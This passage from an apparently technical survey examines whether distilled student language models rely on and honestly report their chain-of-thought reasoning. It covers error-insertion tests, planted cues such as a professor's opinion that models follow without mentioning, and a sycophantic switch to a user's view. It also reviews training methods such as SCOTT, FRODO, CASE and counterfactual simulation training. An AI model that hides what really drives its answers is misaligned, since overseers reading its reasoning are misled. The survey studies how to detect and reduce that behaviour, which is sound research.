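Students may also depend on a number in the trace without needing the whole trace. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that inserting a wrong value disrupted answers more than deleting the end of the trace, especially in students of DeepSeek-R1. Deletion may have had less effect because the students finished the calculation internally or remembered the answers to familiar problems.

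### Harder tasks make errors more influential

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tested inserted errors on a larger scale. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of the model's rationale, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. They counted a wrong answer as following the error, and the table shows how often this happened.

| Errors followed (%) | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
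|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek's 7B student | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Gemma seldom followed errors on easy arithmetic but often did on harder tasks. Difficulty mattered much more than the kind of error. When the researchers changed numbers in multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, Gemma followed the error 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K.

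The student followed far fewer errors than the other two models on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. The paper attributes this to reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek trained the student only on written traces, from which it may have learned to check its steps. The experiment altered the explanation that follows the trace, so the student may also have taken the right answer from its original trace, if that was still in its context.

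The student's low starting accuracy is another reason for caution. The model answered only 38.5% of GSM8K questions correctly in this setup, which evidently suited it badly, since DeepSeek reported that it scored 92.8% on the harder MATH-500. The researchers kept only 1,603 of its continuations, compared with 21,238 for Gemma, and their selection favored longer explanations.

Silent recovery was also hard to tell from open correction. Of the continuations that didn't follow the error, between 4.0% and 89.2% counted as silent, depending on the judge's instructions. Whether the model followed the error at all is the safer measure, because two human annotators agreed on it in every case.

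#### An early result on fine-tuning

Task difficulty complicates any comparison of a model before and after training. If training makes a task easier, the model may rely less on its written steps simply because it no longer needs them.

In an early study, *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, commonsense and mathematics questions, then cut the models' rationales short, reworded them or replaced parts with filler. On average, the models relied less on their rationales after fine-tuning, most clearly when a small model had trained on tasks that require little reasoning.

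The training text contained only questions and answers, except on GSM8K, so the study mostly shows the effects of training a model to answer without writing reasons, rather than those of rationale distillation. Lobo and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned Llama models often wrote poor rationales, and relying on a poor rationale can make an answer worse. The later results from Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest the opposite for students trained on full traces, but their immediate-answer test has its own problems.

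### Do students mention the cues that sway them?

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also planted two kinds of cue: a professor's opinion and a block of metadata that contained an answer. The table shows how often the rationale credited the cue when the cue had changed the answer, after a correction for random switches.

| Admission rate (%) | Professor, CSQA | Professor, GPQA | Metadata, CSQA | Metadata, GPQA |
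|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning model) | 40 | 42 | 68 | 44 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 42 | 41 | 72 | 33 |
| DeepSeek's 7B student | 42 | 46 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek's 8B student | 34 | 51 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 33 | 43 | 41 | 17 |

When the cue was the professor's opinion, the students did about as well as the reasoning models and much better than the instruction-tuned ones. When the cue was the metadata, the two small students almost never mentioned it, so testing only one cue would have given a misleading picture of them.

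The unfaithful rationales could still influence the answer. In the two small students, confidence in the planted answer often rose over the course of a rationale that never credited the cue. In the carpet problem, this would be like writing 165 + 16 = 181 to match the professor and then taking 181 from that line. The reasoning models, by contrast, were usually confident in the planted answer from the start, so they relied little on the rationale even when it went on to credit the cue.

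#### The student and its own teacher

Chua and Evans compared DeepSeek-R1 with a student, Llama 70B trained on R1's traces, using the same cues for both. In the second test, every solved example in the prompt had a black square beside the correct option, and the new question had one beside an option that could be wrong.

| Admission rate (%) | Professor's opinion | Black square |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 59 | 25 |
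| Llama 70B (student) | 48 | 9 |

The original Llama model almost never credited the professor, so the student seems to have learned much of this habit from the traces. (The paper's text gives the original model's rate as near 0%, but its table lists 7.7% for Llama 3.3 70B.) The student learned less of the habit for the subtler cue. Smaller students generally did worse.

The teacher's rates have margins of error of six to seven points, so chance could account for part of the 11-point gap when the cue was a professor's opinion. Each rate also covers only the questions on which that model switched its answer, and these may differ between teacher and student. This is still the best available evidence that admitting an influence can transfer through distillation, since nobody had trained the student specifically to acknowledge cues.

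In a larger survey, Young found admission rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open reasoning models. These results can't extend the comparison because all 12 models had gone through reinforcement learning, so none was a student trained only on a teacher's traces.

### Better answers that depend less on the evidence

A student can become more accurate while responding less to the evidence it is supposed to use. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about scientific papers, changing the fact that determined each answer and updating any passages that depended on that fact. The same test on the carpet problem would change Jesse's 16 square feet to 20 and check whether the student now answers 145.

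They call it *evidence bypass* when a student answers the original correctly but keeps that answer after the change:

Bypass = (correct original answers that stay the same after the change) / (all correct original answers)

The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the teacher was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. The table shows results on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers on language processing. The last column gives the share of the response's relevant claims that the paper supports.

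| Training (results in %) | Correct on original | Correct on changed paper | Bypass | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 69.8 |
| Answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 67.5 |
| Teacher's rationales with right answers | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 64.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |

The methods that improved accuracy more on the original papers also made the student worse at adapting to a changed one. The bypass rates cover slightly different questions for each student, but this can't explain the increase, because bypass roughly doubled as a share of all questions after on-policy distillation, from about 10% to 19%. The pattern was similar on a second dataset, where the student gained 2.1 points on the original papers and lost 2.6 on the changed ones.

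On-policy distillation also reduced how often the student correctly declined to answer. When Xu and colleagues deleted the necessary evidence, the rate fell from 22.0% to 14.4%. Rewording the paper or adding irrelevant text made little difference, so the problem was specific to changes in the evidence that determined the answer.

Bypass rose most on questions where the untrained student already favoured the original answer without seeing the paper. It rose by about 20 points in the quarter of questions where this preference was strongest and 5 points in the quarter where it was weakest. On-policy distillation with reverse KL gives most weight to tokens the student already tends to write, which may reinforce such preferences. Switching to forward KL reduced bypass to 28.8%, but accuracy on the original papers fell to 50.7%.

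Changing the training signal can also avoid the problem. When Xu and colleagues showed the teacher the exact passage containing the answer, the student reached 60.6% on the original papers and bypass fell to 14.8%, below its level before training. Their own method, which trains on both versions of each paper, reduced bypass to 25.9%.

These tests measure whether the student's answer depends on the supplied paper, not whether it depends on the student's rationale. They still reveal a failure that a reader could easily miss, in which the student cites the paper in its explanation but would have given the same answer without the paper.

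### Comparisons that are still missing

No published study seems to have tested a student and its own teacher on the same questions by cutting their rationales short or inserting errors, so we don't know whether students inherit their teacher's reliance on written steps. Such a study should also test the student before distillation and compare questions of similar difficulty for each model, since a model can rely less on written steps when a question is easier.

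The students in the cue tests wrote the rationale before the answer, so the results don't show whether an answer-first student or one of Hsieh and colleagues' two-task students would acknowledge a cue's influence. None of these studies tested whether readers could use a distilled student's rationale to predict its answers to changed questions, although that test would work for all three formats.

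## Can training make a student's rationale faithful?

Ordinary distillation does little to make a student use its rationale. The answer term of the loss, −log P_S(a | x, r), falls when the student gives the right answer after the rationale, even if it took that answer straight from the question x. Many training sets contain patterns that link questions to answers. A student can learn those patterns as a shortcut, separately learn to write rationales like the teacher's, and do well on both without connecting them. Several methods introduced since 2023 aim to prevent the student from using the shortcut or to make it report doing so.

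### Training a student to follow its rationale

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, thought the problem began with the teacher. They found that of 100 rationales written by GPT-3, 42% added nothing to the question and 37% did not justify the answer, and a student can't learn to use rationales like these.

Their teacher was GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion weights. It sees the correct answer a, and at each step it chooses the token t with the highest value of:

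log P_T(t | x, a, r so far) + log [P_T(t | x, a, r so far) / P_T(t | x, a′, r so far)]

Here a′ is a wrong answer or an empty string. The first part favours likely tokens, and the second favours tokens that the correct answer makes more likely. Suppose the teacher has written "165" in the carpet problem. Given the correct answer, 149, it assigns 0.6 to "square" and 0.3 to a minus sign. Given the wrong answer 181, it still assigns 0.6 to "square" but only 0.02 to the minus sign. "Square" scores −0.5 and the minus sign 1.5, so the teacher writes the minus sign, although "square" is more likely.

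When the question was whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, ordinary decoding produced the rationale that the back is not a fruit, while contrasting the two answers produced the rationale that people need their spine to support the body. Human annotators judged that 63% of the contrastive rationales for StrategyQA supported the answer, compared with 48% of the ordinary ones, though the annotators agreed only moderately with each other. These rationales are answer-conditioned, a type that did serious harm in mathematics but no clear harm on multiple-choice questions like the ones used here.

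The other half of the method changes the student's training. The teacher also writes a rationale r′ for a wrong answer a′, and the student has to give that wrong answer when it receives r′:

L = −log P_S(r, a | x) − log P_S(a′ | x, r′)

The carpet problem would give this pair:

| | Rationale | Answer | What the student learns to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 11 × 15 = 165, and 165 − 16 = 149 | 149 | The rationale and the answer |
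| Counterfactual | 11 × 15 = 165, and 165 + 16 = 181 | 181 | Only the answer |

Both rows have the same question, so the student can't determine the answer from the question alone. If it ignores the rationale, the best it can do is split its probability evenly between 149 and 181, for a loss of about 0.7 on each answer. It can bring both losses close to zero by using the rationale's last line.

The training text also carries a tag, "Factual" or "Counterfactual", so on a yes/no question a student could learn to flip its answer whenever it sees "Counterfactual", without reading the rationale. The results suggest that students didn't rely entirely on this shortcut, since the extra loss made them more sensitive to their rationales even on a true/false dataset.

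#### What the students gained

The students were T5 models with 3 billion weights, trained on four sets of commonsense and factual questions. To score faithfulness, Wang and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the student's answer, and measured how much more accurate its predictions were with the rationale than without it. Contrastive rationales generally raised this score, and the counterfactual loss raised it further, while the students' accuracy stayed about the same. However, a rationale that ends with "Thus, someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries" makes the student's answer easy to predict whether or not the student used the rationale.

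In a second, more convincing test, the researchers randomly replaced half the tokens in each student's rationale before it answered. A student trained on human rationales lost as little as 1.1% of its accuracy on CSQA, so its answers depended little on what it wrote. The students trained with both halves of the method lost more accuracy. They also gained more when the researchers gave them better rationales, which is useful if a person wants to change a student's answer by correcting its reasoning.

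The claim that accuracy doesn't suffer has held up less well. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a LLaMA2-7B student averaged 31.6% over five benchmarks with SCOTT and 44.3% with ordinary distillation. The paper proposes a rival method, and its list of baselines mentions only the counterfactual data from SCOTT, so the comparison may have left out SCOTT's contrastive half.

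### Separating the writer from the reasoner

In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) introduce FRODO, a method that splits the student into two models. One writes the rationale, and the other reads the question and the rationale and gives the answer.

The first model learns by *direct preference optimization*, which raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one. The preferred text is a correct rationale, and the rejected one is irrelevant or leads to a different answer. The second model has three losses. Two are the answer losses from SCOTT, for a correct rationale r and a counterfactual r′. The third compares the score h that the model gives the correct answer after each rationale:

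L_margin = max(0, 1 − [h(x, r, a) − h(x, r′, a)])

This loss reaches zero only when the correct answer scores at least one point higher after the correct rationale. In the carpet problem, the score of 149 should drop if the rationale adds the 16 square feet. (The paper prints the formula with the opposite sign before the difference, which would train the model to do the reverse of what the text describes.)

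To measure the result, Paul and colleagues used the rationale's *indirect effect* on the answer:

Indirect effect = accuracy with the original rationale − accuracy with a rationale for a changed question

One question asks whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. The changed version asks about Neptune, who is also a sea god, so its rationale supports the opposite answer. If the model still answers the Vulcan question correctly after reading the Neptune rationale, the rationale had little effect. For small models, GPT-4 wrote both rationales.

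| T5 student with 3 billion weights | StrategyQA, accuracy (%) | StrategyQA, indirect effect | QuaRel, accuracy (%) | QuaRel, indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 65.1 | 32.2 | 84.2 | 29.2 |
| FRODO | 82.1 | 39.9 | 93.5 | 31.2 |

FRODO greatly improved accuracy, but the indirect effect rose by only 7.7 and 2.0 points. An indirect effect of 40 is also far from the maximum of 100, which a model would reach if it always followed the rationale. The score partly measures reading ability, because a model that misinterprets a good rationale scores lower even if it uses it. Removing the counterfactual loss lowered the StrategyQA figure to 34.6, so that loss seems to account for much of the improvement.

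Using two models doesn't close the shortcut, because the second one, unlike the answering network in ExplainThenPredict, still sees the question.

### A student can follow its rationale and still hide the cause

SCOTT and FRODO train a student to rely on its rationale, but that doesn't make the rationale complete. Suppose a student writes 165 + 16 = 181 to match a professor's opinion, then takes its answer from that line. It would do well on their tests even though its rationale never mentions the professor. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not evaluate the model's real internal process.

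*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a stricter successor, has the same difficulty. It defines a rationale as faithful if the question influences the answer only through the rationale, or P(a | x, r) = P(a | r). A rationale shaped by the professor's opinion would meet this condition as long as the opinion influenced the answer only through the false addition.

CASE adds two kinds of training example to SCOTT's counterfactuals. One puts a misleading hint in the question but keeps the correct rationale and answer, and the other removes the question. CASE also blocks attention from the answer to the question. Across three models and four benchmarks, its faithfulness scores were on average 37% higher, in relative terms, than those of the strongest earlier methods, with competitive accuracy. The training design almost guarantees some of this gain, because one of the tests replaces the rationale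 with dots, which leaves very little to base an answer on when attention to the question is also blocked.

Even the block is incomplete, because the network formed its internal record of each rationale token while it still had access to the question. That record may contain information that the words do not. Deleting the question and reprocessing only the rationale prevents this, but it gave lower accuracy and faithfulness scores than the block.

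Training a student to follow every rationale has another disadvantage. The counterfactual row in the table above trains it to answer 181 after an addition that makes no sense. A user would usually prefer a student that detects the mistake. In GSM8K tests by Paul and colleagues, GPT-4 often rejected the altered steps and calculated the right answer, which lowered its indirect effect.

### Rewarding rationales that predict other answers

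Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward the report itself. Their method doesn't require the model to stop following the professor, only to write a rationale that reveals when it does:

1. They put a cue in a question, such as a professor's opinion, and the model writes a rationale and an answer.
2. The model also answers the question without the cue.
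3. A second model, the *simulator*, reads the first rationale and answer and predicts the second answer.
4. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the rationale to say how the cue affected it, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Training makes the successful rationale r⁺ more likely and the failed one r⁻ less likely.

For the carpet problem, a successful rationale might calculate 149 and then state that the answer will be 181 because the professor thinks so. The simulator can infer that the model would answer 149 without the professor. With a⁺ and a⁻ as the answers that follow the two rationales, the loss is roughly:

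L = −R log P(r⁺, a⁺ | x) − 0.4 R log[1 − P(r⁻, a⁻ | x)]

R is a weight, which is larger when the rationale helped or misled the simulator compared with seeing the answer alone.

A model could get a high score by blaming every cue it sees, so Hase and Potts combine two rates. *Recall* is the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects, and *specificity* is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly leaves alone:

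G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

On sentence pairs from the dataset behind *e-SNLI*, training raised recall for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. On MMLU, G-mean rose by about 35 points. Predictions from the answer alone did not improve, so the gain came from the rationales. Explaining the test in the prompt gave a gain of 11 points, compared with 36 from training.

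In one example, a woman ate the last donut, which her husband had been saving, and the user thinks this was not wrong. Before training, the model agreed and gave reasons that did not mention the user's view. After training, it argued that eating the donut was wrong, then said it would change its answer to match the user's view. The rationale now reveals the user's influence, but the model may also be reasoning differently from before. Training can make a rationale faithful by changing what it reports, how the model reasons, or both.

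#### How far the honesty extends

The improvement carried over to cues and subjects outside the training set. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, gained 28 to 47 points on three other datasets after training with cues on MMLU. This is good evidence that the model did not just memorise a few confessions.

Training helped less with cues against an option, such as a hidden comment that marks it as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, training on such cues raised G-mean only from 53% to 57%, while training on cues in favour of an option raised it from 34% to 72%.

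Hase and Potts also tried ordinary changes to a question, such as asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four main datasets, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from better rationales, and on MMLU there was no improvement. Training on cues did not help with these questions either.

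Part of the reason may be that cues are an easier case. Every question had two options, so a simulator that learns that the cue changed the answer can choose the other option without knowing how the model solves the problem. With an ordinary changed question, the model also can't foresee what its rationale should cover. In a related experiment, the cue appeared only in the second question, and the model had to guess which cue to discuss.

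### When the score comes from a judge

CoPeD, a method by Xie and colleagues, takes almost the opposite approach to SCOTT by teaching the student to correct wrong rationales. In the carpet problem, the student would read 165 + 16 = 181 with a label marking the rationale as wrong, and learn to write 165 − 16 = 149. In a separate task, it learns to write a correct rationale, a statement that the rationale is right, and the answer.

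CoPeD also gives more weight to training examples whose rationales seem to support their answers. If L_r is the loss on the rationale and L_a the loss on the answer, the weight falls as this sum rises:

L_r + L_a + |L_r − L_a|

The sum is always twice the larger of the two losses, so an example gets a high weight when both parts are easy for the student to predict. But the answer can be easy to predict because of the shortcut that CoPeD is meant to remove. The weight therefore can't be used to tell a rationale that supports its answer from one that the student doesn't need.

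With ChatGPT as the teacher, a LLaMA2-7B student reached 69.8% accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard when trained with CoPeD, compared with 58.5% under ordinary distillation. Its "faithfulness" score was also higher, at 81.2% compared with 74.2%. This score averages ChatGPT's and GPT-4's ratings of whether the answer can be derived from the rationale, so it measures consistency between the rationale and the answer. The two judges' scores for the ordinary student differed considerably, at 80.5% and 67.9%.

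The improvement is still useful. In one case, the ordinary student correctly wrote that a dog leash was fuchsia and then answered that it was turquoise, while the CoPeD student answered correctly. But the judge can't show whether the CoPeD student used its sentence about fuchsia to answer. An error-insertion test might give CoPeD a low reliance score because it trains students to repair errors. The students don't seem to have learned to find errors themselves, though, since Xie and colleagues found that the student could hardly tell whether its own rationale was right.

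### Does training for one test improve the others?

Each of these methods did best on a test close to its own training signal. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this problem directly in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They sampled several rationales for each question, scored them with one faithfulness test, trained the model towards the highest-scoring ones, and then ran the other tests.

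Four of the tests alter the written rationale by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, rewording it or replacing it with filler. Training for one of these improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA, a set of logic questions. About 36 on each dataset would have improved by chance, so there is some transfer between tests, but a developer can't rely on it.

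A different kind of test makes the model unlearn the knowledge in a written step and checks whether its answer changes. Training for this test was more dependable and improved scores on the tests of written text in 47 of 55 cases, but the gains were small. On OpenBookQA, training for the unlearning test raised the score on that same test by only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes the same experiments, also reports a case in which training on cut-off rationales hardly changed the score on the test that cuts rationales off.

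### The cost in accuracy

An early attempt to train models for faithfulness had discouraging results. In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) scored rationales by cutting them short, then fine-tuned models on their own highest-scoring rationales. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on algebra, logic and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The paper calls the score, which runs from 0 to 1, faithfulness, but it measures reliance.

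| Fine-tuning | Algebra: accuracy (%), reliance | Logic: accuracy (%), reliance | TruthfulQA: accuracy (%), reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43, 0.61 | 38, 0.41 | 56, 0.23 |
| Answers only | 43, 0.68 | 44, 0.65 | 75, 0.23 |
| All of the model's rationales | 45, 0.62 | 42, 0.48 | 51, 0.27 |
| Only the highest-scoring rationales | 43, 0.63 | 45, 0.44 | 55, 0.31 |

The paper reports that training for faithfulness left accuracy on TruthfulQA about 20 points lower than training on answers alone did. Accuracy was only one point lower than the untrained model's, well within the margin of error. Most of the 20-point gap is therefore a gain from answer-only training that training for faithfulness didn't produce.

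The reliance scores are harder to interpret. On algebra and logic, the model relied most on its rationales after training on data that contained none. The paper doesn't explain this, and Lobo and colleagues found the opposite on average after similar training. GPT-3.5's reliance on its rationales for the logic questions rose from 0.40 to 0.51 after training on the highest-scoring rationales and to 0.49 after training on unselected ones, so selecting for faithfulness added only 0.02.

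The 2026 results partly answer this question. Hase and Potts's training usually lowered accuracy by only one or two points, and its gains in faithfulness carried over to new datasets, unlike those of Ley and colleagues. But they measured whether a rationale reveals a cue, not whether cutting the rationale short changes the answer. CASE used the truncation test and reports higher scores with competitive accuracy. Its scores are higher partly because it blocks the model's access to the question. Neither result shows that a single kind of training makes a rationale both complete and necessary for the answer.

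Forcing a student to use its rationale can be expected to lower accuracy more than training it to admit to a shortcut. A shortcut from question to answer is often accurate, especially in a model that already knows a lot. In the SCOTT experiments, larger students were more accurate but less faithful, and the student trained on human rationales was slightly more accurate than the rest but largely ignored what it wrote. If such a student has to use its rationale, mistakes in the rationale can make the answer wrong. FRODO shows that this loss of accuracy is avoidable when the student also learns to write better rationales. A model trained to admit to a shortcut can keep using it, so its accuracy is less likely to fall.
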